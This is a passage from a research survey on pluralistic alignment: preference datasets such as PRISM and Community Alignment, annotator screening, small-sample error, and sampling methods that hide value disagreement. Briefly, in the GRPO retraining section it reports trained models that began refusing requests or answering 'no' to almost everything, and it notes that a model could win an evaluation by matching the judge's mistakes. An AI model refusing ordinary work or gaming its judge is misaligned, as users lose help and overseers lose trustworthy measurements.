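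How well a model did also depended on the subject of conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects and poorly in unguided chats, while Claude 2 did the opposite. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower than they do when the same method is applied to Chatbot Arena votes. This may be partly because of how they handle sensitive questions, since outright refusals lowered scores sharply and phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered them somewhat less. Longer replies and replies ending with a question scored higher. But together these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

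In their third analysis, Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when some participants pick a model for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people, took the model each group rated highest on average, and measured how the rest of the sample rated it. Small groups more often picked a model that the population liked less. In the American sample, average satisfaction was higher when 100 white participants picked than when a representative 100 did, but non-white participants were less satisfied, which the average alone would hide.

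No model was the favourite most of the time. Even the model that Americans chose most often was a participant's favourite among the opening replies only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if four models were equally good. The disagreement is real, but it reflects taste as well as values, and also luck, because each participant saw only a few replies from each model.

Comparing PRISM's two stages also shows that a survey of what people value is an uncertain guide to what they will choose. Almost all participants said that factuality, fluency and helpfulness mattered, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed far more about whether a model should reflect their values, with an average of 54 and answers spread widely in both directions. These stated priorities correlated only weakly with the reasons participants gave, after a conversation, for preferring a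 reply. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the subject of the conversation, the models or the design of the task may be responsible.

### Community Alignment

Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, built Community Alignment to fill some of these gaps. Its 3,603 annotators, who live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, made 233,319 comparisons, 66% of which are not in English. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. In most respects, Community Alignment is the largest public record of individual people's choices between chatbot responses. Movva and colleagues analysed this dataset.

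A data-labelling company supplied the annotators, whose pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour depending on their country and education, compared with £9 an hour in PRISM. Each conversation lasted two to four turns, and at each turn the annotator chose among four candidate responses. Some opening prompts came from the researchers, and the annotators wrote the rest and all later prompts. For the first turn, a model generated three responses together so that they would differ (negatively correlated sampling), and Meta's Llama model generated the fourth in its default behaviour. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. The researchers trained the annotators, tested their attention and audited their written explanations.

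For 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, at least ten annotators judged the same set of responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call this a first for a preference dataset, apart from the safety ratings in DICES. But MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues traced the causes of disagreement, also had several annotators per pair. Community Alignment has more annotators per prompt, draws them from different countries and includes their identifiers. The overlap covers only the opening turn, because conversations diverge once annotators write their own follow-ups.

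Researchers have already used Community Alignment to study single countries. *PLURAL* (2026) introduces a dataset of preference pairs derived from value surveys and tests it against Community Alignment's Indian and Brazilian data. For that comparison, the researchers kept only the prompts that annotators had written, because the instructions asked for prompts that reflected the annotators' values. That left 53,988 rows of training data for India and 32,648 for Brazil, compared with roughly 18,000 per country in *PLURAL*. They did not use PRISM, which they describe as heavily Western, with too few people per country to train a country-specific model.

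Five countries is a small sample, and two of them are neighbours in western Europe. A labelling company's workforce also cannot represent a national population on characteristics that the annotators were not balanced for, such as politics.

### Opinion polls

Social scientists have been recording differences in values for decades, and language-model researchers have turned some of their polls into test sets. OpinionQA uses polls of Americans, and GlobalOpinionQA uses polls from many countries. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) evaluates its method on a version of GlobalOpinionQA with 2,088 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Global Attitudes Survey, on topics such as religion, governance and social norms. For each question, this version gives the share of respondents in each surveyed country who picked each option. It contains 28,763 country-question pairs, or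 about 14 countries per question.

These survey records are much stronger evidence of value divergence than preference pairs are. Polling organisations choose respondents to represent a population, everyone answers the same question, and nobody marks an answer as wrong. Respondents are not judging a chatbot's replies, so layout and length cannot affect the result.

Polls about people's values don't show how those people want an AI model to respond. A poll can show that 40% of a population thinks religion is very important in life, but not whether those people want a chatbot to mention God when they ask for help with a loss. Some will want comfort from their faith. Others will think a machine shouldn't pray with anyone, or will already have a priest and want advice about the funeral. A person who opposes abortion may still prefer a reply that sets out both sides. In PRISM, where participants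 wrote rules for an AI model, "unbiased" and "neutral" were among the most frequent adjectives, and many of the people who used them presumably have strong opinions of their own.

A poll answer also has no prompt or pair of responses, so a developer must invent both before using it in the usual training methods. GlobalOpinionQA publishes only the share of people in each country who chose each answer (the second of Prabhakaran and colleagues' four levels of release), so its users cannot link one person's answers to each other.

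Shares for whole countries can also hide large errors in a model's predictions about the people within them. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two groups of equal size, one of which picks an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second matches the overall figure of 50% but is wrong by 60 points for each group. OpinionQA allows comparisons between demographic groups, which would expose this mistake. But Wu and Bodhwani point out that an estimate for people of one age, gender and religion may rest on far fewer respondents than an estimate for any one of those categories, which makes it less certain.

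### Why there are so few

Cost is the reason researchers mention most. Kirk and colleagues paid their participants about £14,850 in total, or £10 each for a little over an hour, in which the median participant made 19 comparisons. At that pace, which includes time spent on the survey, Community Alignment would have taken around 15,000 hours of work and cost between $420,000 and $1.35 million in pay. This is a rough guess, since its annotators may have worked faster or slower, and it excludes the labelling company's fees and the researchers' own time.

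Such data also goes out of date quickly. Ethics approval, building an interface and checking the data all take months. When Kirk and colleagues published PRISM in April 2024, the 21 models it covered were already falling behind newer ones such as Claude 3 and Llama 3. They observe that the expense and inconvenience of collecting human data make substitutes attractive, including votes scraped from Reddit and language models used in place of annotators.

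Privacy limits what researchers can release. Participants in PRISM discussed abortion, religion, disputes at work and intimate relationships, and the dataset links those conversations to their age, ethnicity, faith, country of birth and their own description of their values. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with identifiers, obtained consent for publication and searched for personal information. Software flagged 167 passages written by participants, and a manual check found no real personal details in them. The terms of use forbid trying to identify anyone, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the risk remains. It is highest for the people who add most to the dataset's diversity, since the only participant from a country is easier to recognise than one of 338 Americans. The researchers gave up balancing men and women in some countries because the few people available there would have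 been too easy to identify.

Companies collect far more preference data than they publish. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, and companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep such records private. Kilcher and colleagues give this as a motive for OpenAssistant, writing that human feedback data "is expensive to create and often remains proprietary." They don't say how much exists, and outsiders can't count it. It is also unclear how useful the private data would be here. If most of it resembles InstructGPT's, it would add many examples but little evidence about values.

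Recruitment platforms have few workers outside a handful of countries. Kirk and colleagues wanted fluent English speakers who still lived in their birth country, and they list how many were available on Prolific.

| Place of residence | Eligible people on Prolific | Participants in PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 36,205 | 386 |
| United Kingdom | 33,678 | 341 |
| South Africa | 6,584 | 88 |
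| Portugal | 3,284 | 7 |
| Mexico | 1,943 | 69 |
| Israel | 272 | 61 |
| Asia (one combined study) | 32 | 18 |

Nearly 70% of the eligible people on Prolific lived in the United States or Britain, and all those in Africa lived in South Africa. The study for Asia recruited more than half of the eligible people there, so Kirk and colleagues could not have recruited a much larger Asian sample through Prolific even with more money. Dropping the requirement for fluent English might have helped, but it would have meant translating the task and using models that worked well in other languages.

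Anthropic tried recruiting workers from other countries on Mechanical Turk, judged their data to be considerably lower in quality, and restricted recruitment there to the United States. It relied on spot checks, not a systematic study. Some of the foreign workers may have written poor English or rushed. But a reviewer looking for good judgement can also mistake an unfamiliar opinion for a bad one, and spot checks would not show which had happened.

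### Screening and instructions that reward agreement

The usual quality control makes even a varied pool of workers more alike. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement, and hired annotators because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. New annotators trained on comparisons the researchers had already judged, with immediate feedback on some. The researchers kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, monitored agreement throughout, and dismissed the weakest performers.

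In an earlier OpenAI project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a small group of trusted annotators built a set of benchmark items, keeping those on which several of them agreed. The researchers then used quality-control questions to identify poor workers and threw away their data. If these questions come from items on which trusted annotators agree, the test leaves out contested questions. Workers can't fail it for having unusual values on those questions, but it also can't show whether they judge them carefully.

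Screening distorts the data more when the trial contains questions about values. Suppose a trial has 20 comparisons, 8 of which involve religion, and annotators must agree with secular researchers on 70%. If a religious annotator disagrees on those 8 and agrees on the other 12, they score 60% and fail the screening. The final dataset then shows high agreement about religion, with no record that the researchers removed the people who disagreed.

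This filtering may not improve the reward models. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering their data generally made reward models less accurate, and that leaving out annotators who agreed less often did not help.

Anthropic chose the annotators for HH-RLHF by how well and how variedly they wrote in their conversations, on the theory that good writers would also judge better. It did not screen them for agreement, and it let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Its researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. Selecting annotators by their writing preserves more disagreement than an agreement test does, though it probably favours educated people with time to spare. The disagreement is still hard to study, because the released data does not show which annotator made each choice.

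The remaining cause is that builders usually show each prompt to only one person. With a fixed budget, they can have 30,000 prompts judged once or 10,000 judged three times, and the extra prompts are usually more useful for training a single reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but they still usually collected one label per comparison so they could label more comparisons. PRISM also has one person per prompt, but because its participants chose their own subjects. If a Mexican participant rates a reply about abortion highly and a Canadian rates a reply about euthanasia poorly, the difference could come from the person, the subject or the model.

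### How little a few choices reveal

PRISM and Community Alignment keep people's choices separate, but they have few choices from each. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often one participant prefers a reply that draws on faith to one that does not. The participant's observed rate is only a sample of her choices, and the usual margin of error at 95% confidence is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

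where p is her true rate and n is the number of choices. The margin is widest when p is 50%, and the table uses that value. The approximation is crude for the smallest n.

| Choices by one person | Where the number comes from | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | PRISM, opening turns only | ±40 points |
| 19 | PRISM, median | ±22 points |
| 26 | Community Alignment, opening turns only | ±19 points |
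| 67 | Community Alignment, median | ±12 points |
| 384 | Needed for a margin of 5 points | ±5 points |

With 19 choices, a truly undecided participant could easily choose the religious reply 30% or 70% of the time. If all 1,500 PRISM participants had made 19 choices and had no leaning, about 95 of them would have chosen one kind of reply at least 14 times. A researcher who did not expect this might report them as a committed minority of 6%. With 67 choices each, almost nobody would look that one-sided by chance.

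People with mild leanings are also easy to misjudge. If someone prefers the religious reply 60% of the time, there is about a 19% chance that they will choose the secular reply more often than the religious one over 19 comparisons. With 67 comparisons, the chance falls to about 5%.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that every choice bears on the value in question. A PRISM participant may have spent one conversation on faith and the other five on football, taxes and recipes, which leaves about three relevant choices. After the opening turn, both replies also come from the same model, and Kirk and colleagues found that such replies were more alike and received closer scores. Turning each rated set of four replies into six preference pairs makes the dataset look larger, but the six pairs were judged on one occasion and add much less information than six pairs judged separately.

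Researchers can reduce the problem by predicting each person's choices partly from those of similar people. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which uses PRISM as a test, identifies similar people with a model that maps each person's feedback to a shared set of learned codes. This works to the extent that people fall into recurring types. It helps less with participants whose values are rare in the dataset, because few others resemble them, and those are the participants that studies of value divergence most need to describe accurately.

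The direct solution is to collect more choices from each person, but 384 comparisons would take around 25 hours at PRISM's pace. Professional annotators do work on that scale. When Anthropic reviewed its workforce, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the HH-RLHF data. If that share held for the whole release, each of them made several thousand choices, enough to estimate a general tendency to within one or two percentage points. But they were Americans whom Anthropic kept on partly for their writing, and the published file does not record who made each choice.

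## How similar candidate responses hide disagreement

Collecting more choices from each annotator would not help if every set of candidate responses expressed the same values. Suppose the model that answers the mourners writes about friends, rest and time in 98% of its responses, and about faith in the other 2%. A set of four responses would include a religious one only about 8% of the time (1 − 0.98⁴). In the other 92% of sets, a religious annotator has to choose among secular replies. She picks the warmest or the shortest, so the dataset records a preference for warmth or brevity. Her choices may well match a secular annotator's.

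Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, argue that most preference datasets have this problem. Dataset builders usually rely on temperature sampling, drawing each response independently from a model with randomness set by a temperature parameter. If the model nearly always answers from one point of view, four independent draws will usually share it. Drawing from several models helps little if they all lean the same way, which Zhang and colleagues call algorithmic monoculture. Their evidence, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, consists of a survey of people, a test of 21 models on the same prompts, and a training experiment.

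### The Inglehart-Welzel dimensions

To say that responses express similar values, researchers need a way to measure values. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from the World Values Survey, a long-running poll that asks people in many countries questions such as how important God is in their lives, whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable, and how proud they are of their nationality. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used factor analysis to find two underlying scales that account for much of the variation in answers to a subset of these questions.

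One scale runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People near the traditional end stress religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride. Those near the secular-rational end put less weight on these and more on reason and individual choice. The other scale runs from survival to self-expression values. Survival values put economic and physical security first, and go with low trust and some suspicion of outsiders. Self-expression values include environmental protection, tolerance of foreigners, equality for women and gay people, and a say in public decisions. The scales are separate, so a devout person can score high on self-expression.

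Zhang and colleagues chose two broad scales, which they don't claim cover everything people disagree about, to make a negative result stronger. A dataset that can't record differences this large is unlikely to record subtler ones. They had first run a small exploratory study with about 200 people in each of five countries. Participants judged ready-made responses to ten prompts and wrote their own preferred responses to four more. Two other dimensions, individualism versus collectivism and views of gender roles, separated people's preferences less clearly.

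### What 15,000 people chose

The polling company YouGov then recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to the national population on age, gender, education and region (and on race in the United States). The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for a travel itinerary, a budget or a summary of *The Great Gatsby*. Each prompt came with four short responses generated by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. One was the model's default answer. For the other three, the researchers asked the model for different perspectives on a value dimension and picked one response for each end of the dimension and one balanced between them. About 70% of the response sets concerned the two Inglehart-Welzel scales.

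For a three-day trip to New York, the survival response recommends famous landmarks and well-known restaurants, and advises against unfamiliar neighbourhoods. The self-expression response sends the visitor to underground music venues in Brooklyn. The balanced response includes the Empire State Building, Chinatown and some free time.

Each participant saw 20 prompts and picked one response to each. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's average scores on the two scales gave their position on a two-dimensional map. In all five countries, most people fell near the middle, but a substantial proportion fell clearly into each corner. The maps looked much the same across countries, which the researchers attribute to the everyday, non-political prompts.

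Chance could produce much of the spread that looks like value divergence. About 14 of each participant's 20 prompts concerned the two scales. The main analysis leaves out every prompt on which the participant preferred the Llama default, and Americans did so 61% of the time. If that rate held for these prompts, an American's position on the map depends on five or six choices, or fewer than three per scale. With so few choices, someone with no leaning who picked at random among the three remaining responses could still appear to have one.

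| Average score on one scale | Chance for a random chooser |
|---|---|
| One third or lower | 37% |
| Exactly one half | 26% |
| Two thirds or higher | 37% |

A population of such people would also cluster around the middle, with about 14% in each corner of the map. *TASTE* (2026), which introduces a dataset of designers' judgements of AI-generated graphics, recommends testing any new preference dataset against random raters before training on it, because an ordinary descriptive report wouldn't reveal that rankings were random. Here a good test would be whether a person's choices on half of the prompts predict their choices on the other half, which the spread of averages can't show.

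Participants chose the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, against the 25% expected if they had chosen at random among all four responses. Zhang and colleagues left these choices out because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so including it gave participants two options at one end of a scale and one at the other. When they put it back, the scores shifted towards self-expression, though a sizeable group in every country still leaned towards survival, and the traditional versus secular-rational scale stayed balanced. But the exclusion also removes the most common American choice from a survey meant to show that models fail to give people what they want.

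People probably choose the default partly for reasons unrelated to their values. When the question is how to change a flat tyre, the default gives instructions for loosening the nuts, raising the car and fitting the spare. The survival response is introduced as a step-by-step guide but contains no steps, and the self-expression response describes changing a tyre as potentially meditative. When the question is how mitochondria came to be part of human cells, the traditional response credits "the divine hand" and ancient wisdom. A devout biology teacher would presumably still choose the response about bacteria. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have judged responses by something other than the intended dimension, and that people might use different criteria for their own questions.

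### How the 41% was computed

The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models and let them answer freely. An LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, decided whether each answer was more secular-rational than the balanced response that participants had seen, and did the same for self-expression. On each value, an answer scored 1 for more, 0 for less and 0.5 for a tie. Averaging the scores over prompts gave each model a position on the same map as the people, and the researchers repeated this 20 times per model. In English, almost every position fell in the corner for secular-rational and self-expression values.

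To compare the two maps, Zhang and colleagues took the models' lowest score on each scale and found that 41% of people scored at or above both minimums. This figure is based on people's average positions, and is not the share of model responses they liked. Someone who preferred the Llama default on twelve of twenty prompts could still fall outside the 41%, because her position depends only on the other eight.

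The method favours the models in one way, since a single unusual run could lower a minimum and bring more people inside the models' range. It also works against them, because the judge called a tie only when its two readings, one for each order of the responses, were exactly equally probable. An answer that leaned very slightly towards self-expression therefore usually counted the same as a strongly self-expressive one, whereas people could choose a balanced response and score 0.5.

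If the models' minimums had been exactly 0.5 on both scales, 63% of random choosers would have reached each minimum, and 40% would have reached both. A figure near 41% is therefore roughly what the method would give for people whose values didn't affect their choices, so it is weak evidence of how many people the models fail to represent. The real participants may still have had leanings, because the exploratory study, which recruited other people, found that the two scales helped to distinguish individual preferences.

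The evidence that the models resemble one another is stronger, at least in English, because it doesn't depend on the participants' scores. In French, Italian and Portuguese the models leaned the same way but less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. The judge agreed with the researchers' own labels on 80–84% of comparisons for the traditional scale and 88–91% for the survival scale, although the responses in those comparisons were chosen to be clearly distinct. Newer releases have since replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B, two of the models tested, and may lean differently.

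Other researchers have measured how similar models' responses are without considering values. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended questions from real users and found that different models often gave very similar answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute how much this shows, because the earlier work compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which would make almost any set of answers look alike. When they used a more demanding comparison, much, but not all, of the similarity disappeared, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

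Their criticism doesn't directly apply to Zhang and colleagues, who measured each answer's position relative to a fixed response instead of its similarity to other answers. But it raises the question, for both, of whether answers written by people would vary more than those written by models. Zhang and colleagues compared responses people chose from a menu with responses models wrote from scratch. If people had also written answers to "How do I change a flat tire on my car?", their answers would probably have resembled one another too.

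### Coverage in sets of four

Annotators seldom see more than four candidate responses, so it matters whether a set of four includes at least one response for each value. Zhang and colleagues call this coverage and measured it for the same everyday prompts.

| Value | Sets containing at least one such response, temperature sampling | Same, negatively correlated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
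| Survival | 30% | 53% |

These are averages across models. Under temperature sampling, 85% of sets had no traditional response for an annotator with those values to pick. Elsewhere the researchers give a looser range, saying that 60–80% of sets lack a traditional or survival response. If every prompt were equally likely to draw a traditional response, a coverage of 15% would mean that about 4% of the models' responses were traditional.

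Raising the temperature does not reliably produce responses with different attitudes, because temperature affects the choice of each next word. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o gave four replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" that varied slightly in wording but had the same attitude. All four began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

Negatively correlated sampling means generating candidate responses together so that each makes similar ones less likely in the same set. Statisticians have formal methods for this, but Zhang and colleagues used only a prompt. They told a single model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", without naming the Inglehart-Welzel values. GPT-4o's replies to the procrastinator then included one suggesting five minutes of work before any chatting, and another saying that life isn't all about productivity. Schaeffer and colleagues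 also found that prompting reliably raised the measured diversity of responses.

The coverage figures show that the method does more than space responses out, which is all its name suggests. If a model writes traditional responses at a fixed rate for a given prompt, spacing works best when no set gets a second one until every set has one. Compared with independent draws, this multiplies coverage by at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75⁴), or 1.46, when a quarter of the responses are traditional. Spacing alone could therefore raise coverage of traditional values from 15% to at most about 22%, and of survival values from 30% to about 44%. The measured figures were 60% and 53%, so the method also made the models write such responses more often.

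This helps anyone who wants the values represented. It also means the candidates are no longer a sample of the responses the model would give a user, and the share of traditional responses in a set depends on the model's interpretation of diverse values. Nearly half of the sets still lacked a survival response.

### Retraining on PRISM's prompts

Whether missing responses matter for training is a separate question, and Zhang and colleagues tested it with PRISM, which they regard as the most diverse open dataset before their own. They kept only the opening prompts of its conversations, using 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and made three versions with different candidate responses:

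- four responses drawn independently from Llama-3.3-70B at a temperature of 1
- PRISM's original responses, drawn from 21 models
- four responses written together by Llama-3.3-70B with the diverse-values prompt

They then discarded the participants' choices. A GPT-4o judge compared the responses in each set. The one that best expressed a given value became the preferred response, and the others were labeled rejected. The researchers repeated this for each of the four values. Each resulting dataset is synthetic preference data that simulates one person judging thousands of sets by a single value, such as tradition.

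They used each dataset in four ways. Prompt steering puts ten of the imagined person's choices in the model's instructions. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the preferred responses. The other two methods train the fine-tuned model further, one with DPO and one with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO the model writes several responses to a prompt, and training favours those that score better than the group's average. Here the same judge scored the model's responses by comparing them with ones in the dataset.

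The measure of success was the win rate, the proportion of test prompts on which the judge found the adapted model's response closer to the value than the original model's. A rate of 50% means that training changed nothing. These are the results for the smaller of two Llama models, with 8 billion parameters, after DPO:

| Value the imagined person cares about | One model, temperature sampling | 21 models, temperature sampling | One model, negatively correlated |
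|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the fine-tuning results as close to chance with temperature sampling and around 70–90% with negatively correlated sampling. This is broadly fair, with exceptions in both directions. Across the three methods that train the model and the two model sizes, 18 of the 24 win rates with negatively correlated sampling reached 70%. Five of the other six were for secular-rational values and ranged from 55% to 64%, probably because the original models already leaned that way and had little room to move. With PRISM's original responses, models reached win rates of 60% to 65% on survival values, so responses from 21 models do give more to learn from than responses from one. Prompt steering hardly worked for survival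 values with any version of the responses. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it did worse with the diverse responses (43%) than with PRISM's own (49%).

The failures occur when all four responses express a value equally. The judge rates them as tied, but the dataset still needs a preferred response, so the researchers' procedure picks one arbitrarily. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses then teaches the model to write what it already writes. DPO trains on differences that are unrelated to the value, so five thousand such pairs are little more useful than fifty.

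In the GRPO experiments, the researchers had to adjust the penalty for drifting from the original model, and they often set it higher for the temperature-sampled versions. With a lower penalty, some models trained on those versions ended up refusing requests or answering "no" to almost everything. A higher penalty keeps a model closer to where it started, which lowers its win rate, but that can't explain the whole gap in win rates. On traditional values, the smaller model had the same penalty with both kinds of Llama responses, and its win rate was 51% with temperature sampling and 83% with negatively correlated sampling.

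### What the judge can and cannot establish

GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and scored the retrained models. This is mostly harmless here because the question is whether a training method can learn some consistent preference from a given set of candidates. If the judge wrongly treats formal language as traditional, a method that learns to write formally has still learned the preference behind the judge's choices. In most evaluations the overlap would be a serious flaw, since a model could win by matching the judge's mistakes. The researchers checked the judge against their own labels for 120 comparisons and report accuracies of 86% on the traditional scale and 78% on the survival scale, with half a point for some near misses. They advise against reading much into small differences.

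The experiment suggests that when candidate responses are sampled in the usual way, even a perfectly consistent person who cares about only one value leaves almost no usable trace of it in the data. Real annotators are inconsistent and care about many things at once, so they would presumably leave even less. Dataset builders therefore have a strong reason to change how they generate candidates.

The experiment doesn't show what PRISM's participants wanted, because it didn't use their choices. Some may have wanted more traditional responses, and others may have found the responses they saw adequate. The experiment also doesn't show that PRISM records no disagreement. Its participants differed over refusals, length and which model they liked, and a method could learn those differences from the original responses.

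The win rates also measure only how strongly a response expresses a value, not how well it answers the question, so a model that brought gender equality into every recipe would have a very high win rate for self-expression. With the usual settings, the larger Llama optimised for self-expression began ending its responses by counting upwards or repeating itself, and the researchers had to strengthen the penalty. In milder cases, training left an odd tone. One adapted model answered a question about a small sustainable garden with advice headed "For the Budget-Conscious", as though it were still writing one of four contrasting responses.

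Zhang and colleagues think they have strong evidence for their negative result, that temperature-sampled datasets fail even on two broad dimensions. They consider their positive result weaker, because they showed only for those dimensions that negatively correlated sampling helps, and would have liked to show it for many other kinds of preference. They expect the best test to come from researchers who use Community Alignment.

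### Whether prompting for diverse values manufactures disagreement

A user who asks how to change a tyre doesn't normally have to choose between security and self-discovery. If a dataset builder presents that choice, annotators will choose differently, and the dataset will show a disagreement that would never have arisen in ordinary use.

The researchers' methods were sensible ways to find disagreement, but they make the datasets a poor guide to how common it is. For the survey, they generated responses along each of their four value dimensions and favoured the dimension on which the responses were most clearly distinct. For Community Alignment, they chose the kinds of prompt they supplied partly based on where the survey had shown the most variation. The diverse-values prompt may also sometimes add values nobody asked about, which may explain the irrelevant talk of sustainability that Movva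 and colleagues found in some responses.

The annotators also had to choose a response even if they had no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines this problem for choices between two responses, where observed disagreement could reflect lasting differences between people, indifference hidden by the forced choice, or both. In *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026), Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues prove that comparisons of two options at a time can't distinguish structured disagreement from noise, and that several standard measures of disagreement need information about at least three options together.

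Pairwise comparisons of a traditional response (T), a balanced one (B) and a secular one (S) can look the same in a divided population and an indifferent one. If half the people rank them T, B, S and the other half S, B, T, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if people have no leanings and all six possible orders are equally common. But if everyone chooses from all three at once, nobody in the divided population picks B, while a third of the indifferent population does. Community Alignment, where people choose among four responses, keeps some of this information for the prompts that many annotators judged. Breaking each choice into preference pairs for training loses this information.

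Offering a religious response doesn't manufacture a preference for it, because an annotator who finds it out of place can pick another, such as the Llama default in each of Community Alignment's opening sets. In the dataset's version of the diverse-values prompt, the researchers also told the model to avoid openings such as "As a X" and to make each response self-contained, so that annotators would be less likely to see the responses as labelled viewpoints. If people consistently chose responses that mentioned faith over the default, across several prompts, it would be hard to attribute that preference to the set of responses offered.

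In the survey, Americans chose the ordinary response 61% of the time, so for most everyday prompts the alternatives were not what most people wanted. They rejected it the other 39% of the time, and a dataset containing only responses like it would have missed what they wanted, whether that was a response reflecting a particular value or a better answer about tyres.

Annotators shown responses that express a range of values might choose whichever one agrees with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded responses in Community Alignment for how far they agreed with claims in the user's messages. In the English portion, the chosen response was more agreeable than a rejected one in 16.5% of comparisons, less agreeable in 15.7%, and equally agreeable in the rest. The chosen response was the single most agreeable of the four in only 4.8% of sets. There was therefore little sign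 that annotators favored agreeable responses, although two thirds of the comparisons were ties and some prompts came from the researchers rather than the annotators.

None of these studies repeated the five-country survey or the retraining on PRISM. Researchers could test directly for manufactured disagreement by showing the same people the same diverse sets of responses twice, some weeks apart, and letting them say that none of the differences matter to them. Annotators who chose the religious reply to the mourner both times, and said that the difference mattered, would be showing a value, while those who switched from the meditative reply about changing a tyre to the practical one would not.

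## Assigning opposed preferences by rule or formula

The simplest way to make synthetic preference data is to decide in advance what each imagined user wants and use a rule or formula to choose between the responses. Because the researcher knows these preferences, as nobody does for PRISM's participants, it is easy to check whether a training method has recovered them.

One reason to assign preferences by rule is that real data is scarce. Dong and colleagues cite the view that a simulation doesn't have to be perfect to help people develop better algorithms. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024), a paper on reward models for people who want different things, adds that real datasets often contain little disagreement. In Pick-a-Pic, a collection of choices between AI-generated images, more than one user labelled 12,487 of the training pairs, and they disagreed on only 701 (6%). Chen and colleagues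 attribute this to the strict instructions that dataset builders give their annotators.

### Splitting existing data by criterion

The easiest method takes a dataset in which people or models have judged responses by several criteria, and treats each criterion as the preferences of a different group of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF. For example, if someone asks how to get into a neighbour's wireless network, one response might explain how and another might refuse. The harmless part marks the refusal as preferred, so an imagined "harmless" user prefers it, while an imagined "helpful" user would presumably prefer the explanation.

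Each pair has a choice under only one of the two instructions, because the two parts of the data come from separate conversations. The conflict appears only when a model trained on one part scores the kind of response found in the other. Some workers may also be in both groups.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces UF-P, which is built from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot responses that GPT-4 had scored for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each type of user cares about one of these attributes. UF-P-2 has a helpfulness type and an honesty type, and UF-P-4 has one type for each of the four attributes.

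As an example with invented scores, suppose someone asks why the leaves of her houseplant are turning yellow.

| Response | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| A: says she is overwatering it and how to stop | 5 | 3 |
| B: lists four possible causes and says it can't tell which one applies | 3 | 5 |

If response A is more helpful and response B is more honest, a simulated user who values helpfulness prefers A and one who values honesty prefers B. Users of the same type give the same answer to any pair, so a researcher can create as many users as the experiment needs. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10,000 users and 25,993 response pairs to study the common situation in which many people each make only a few choices. Each user made about eight choices when there were two types and about sixteen when there were four. The two-type version therefore has about 80,000 recorded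 choices, but they come from two imagined people, each copied 5,000 times.

### Giving opposite instructions

Researchers can also create opposed preferences by writing pairs of conflicting instructions. P-SOUPS (Jang et al., 2023) has three dimensions (expertise, informativeness and style), each with two opposite poles. Combining one pole from each dimension gives eight possible user profiles. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) instead used GPT-4 to simulate annotators who each followed the instruction for just one of the six poles.

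| Dimension | First group wants a response that | Second group wants a response that |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | an elementary school student can easily understand | only a PhD student in the field could understand |
| Informativeness | is concise and to the point | is very informative and leaves out no background |
| Style | is friendly, witty and funny, like a close friend | is unfriendly |

For the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", one response might explain that sunlight contains many colours and that air scatters blue the most, while another might give the formula for Rayleigh scattering. GPT-4 picks the first when given the schoolchild's instruction and the second when given the PhD student's. The same instructions can also be used to write the responses, so that one response in a pair is written to suit the annotator who will judge it.

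DSP, another dataset of this kind, doesn't need a judge. For each prompt, it has four responses that GPT models wrote in different styles and one ordinary response. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) assigns each simulated user one of these five response types as a favourite. The response of that type becomes the preferred one, and the researchers draw the rejected one at random from the other four. For example, when a prompt asks for three things a person needs for a successful job hunt, a user of the "literature" type prefers the answer in rhyming verse.

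### Weighting reward models

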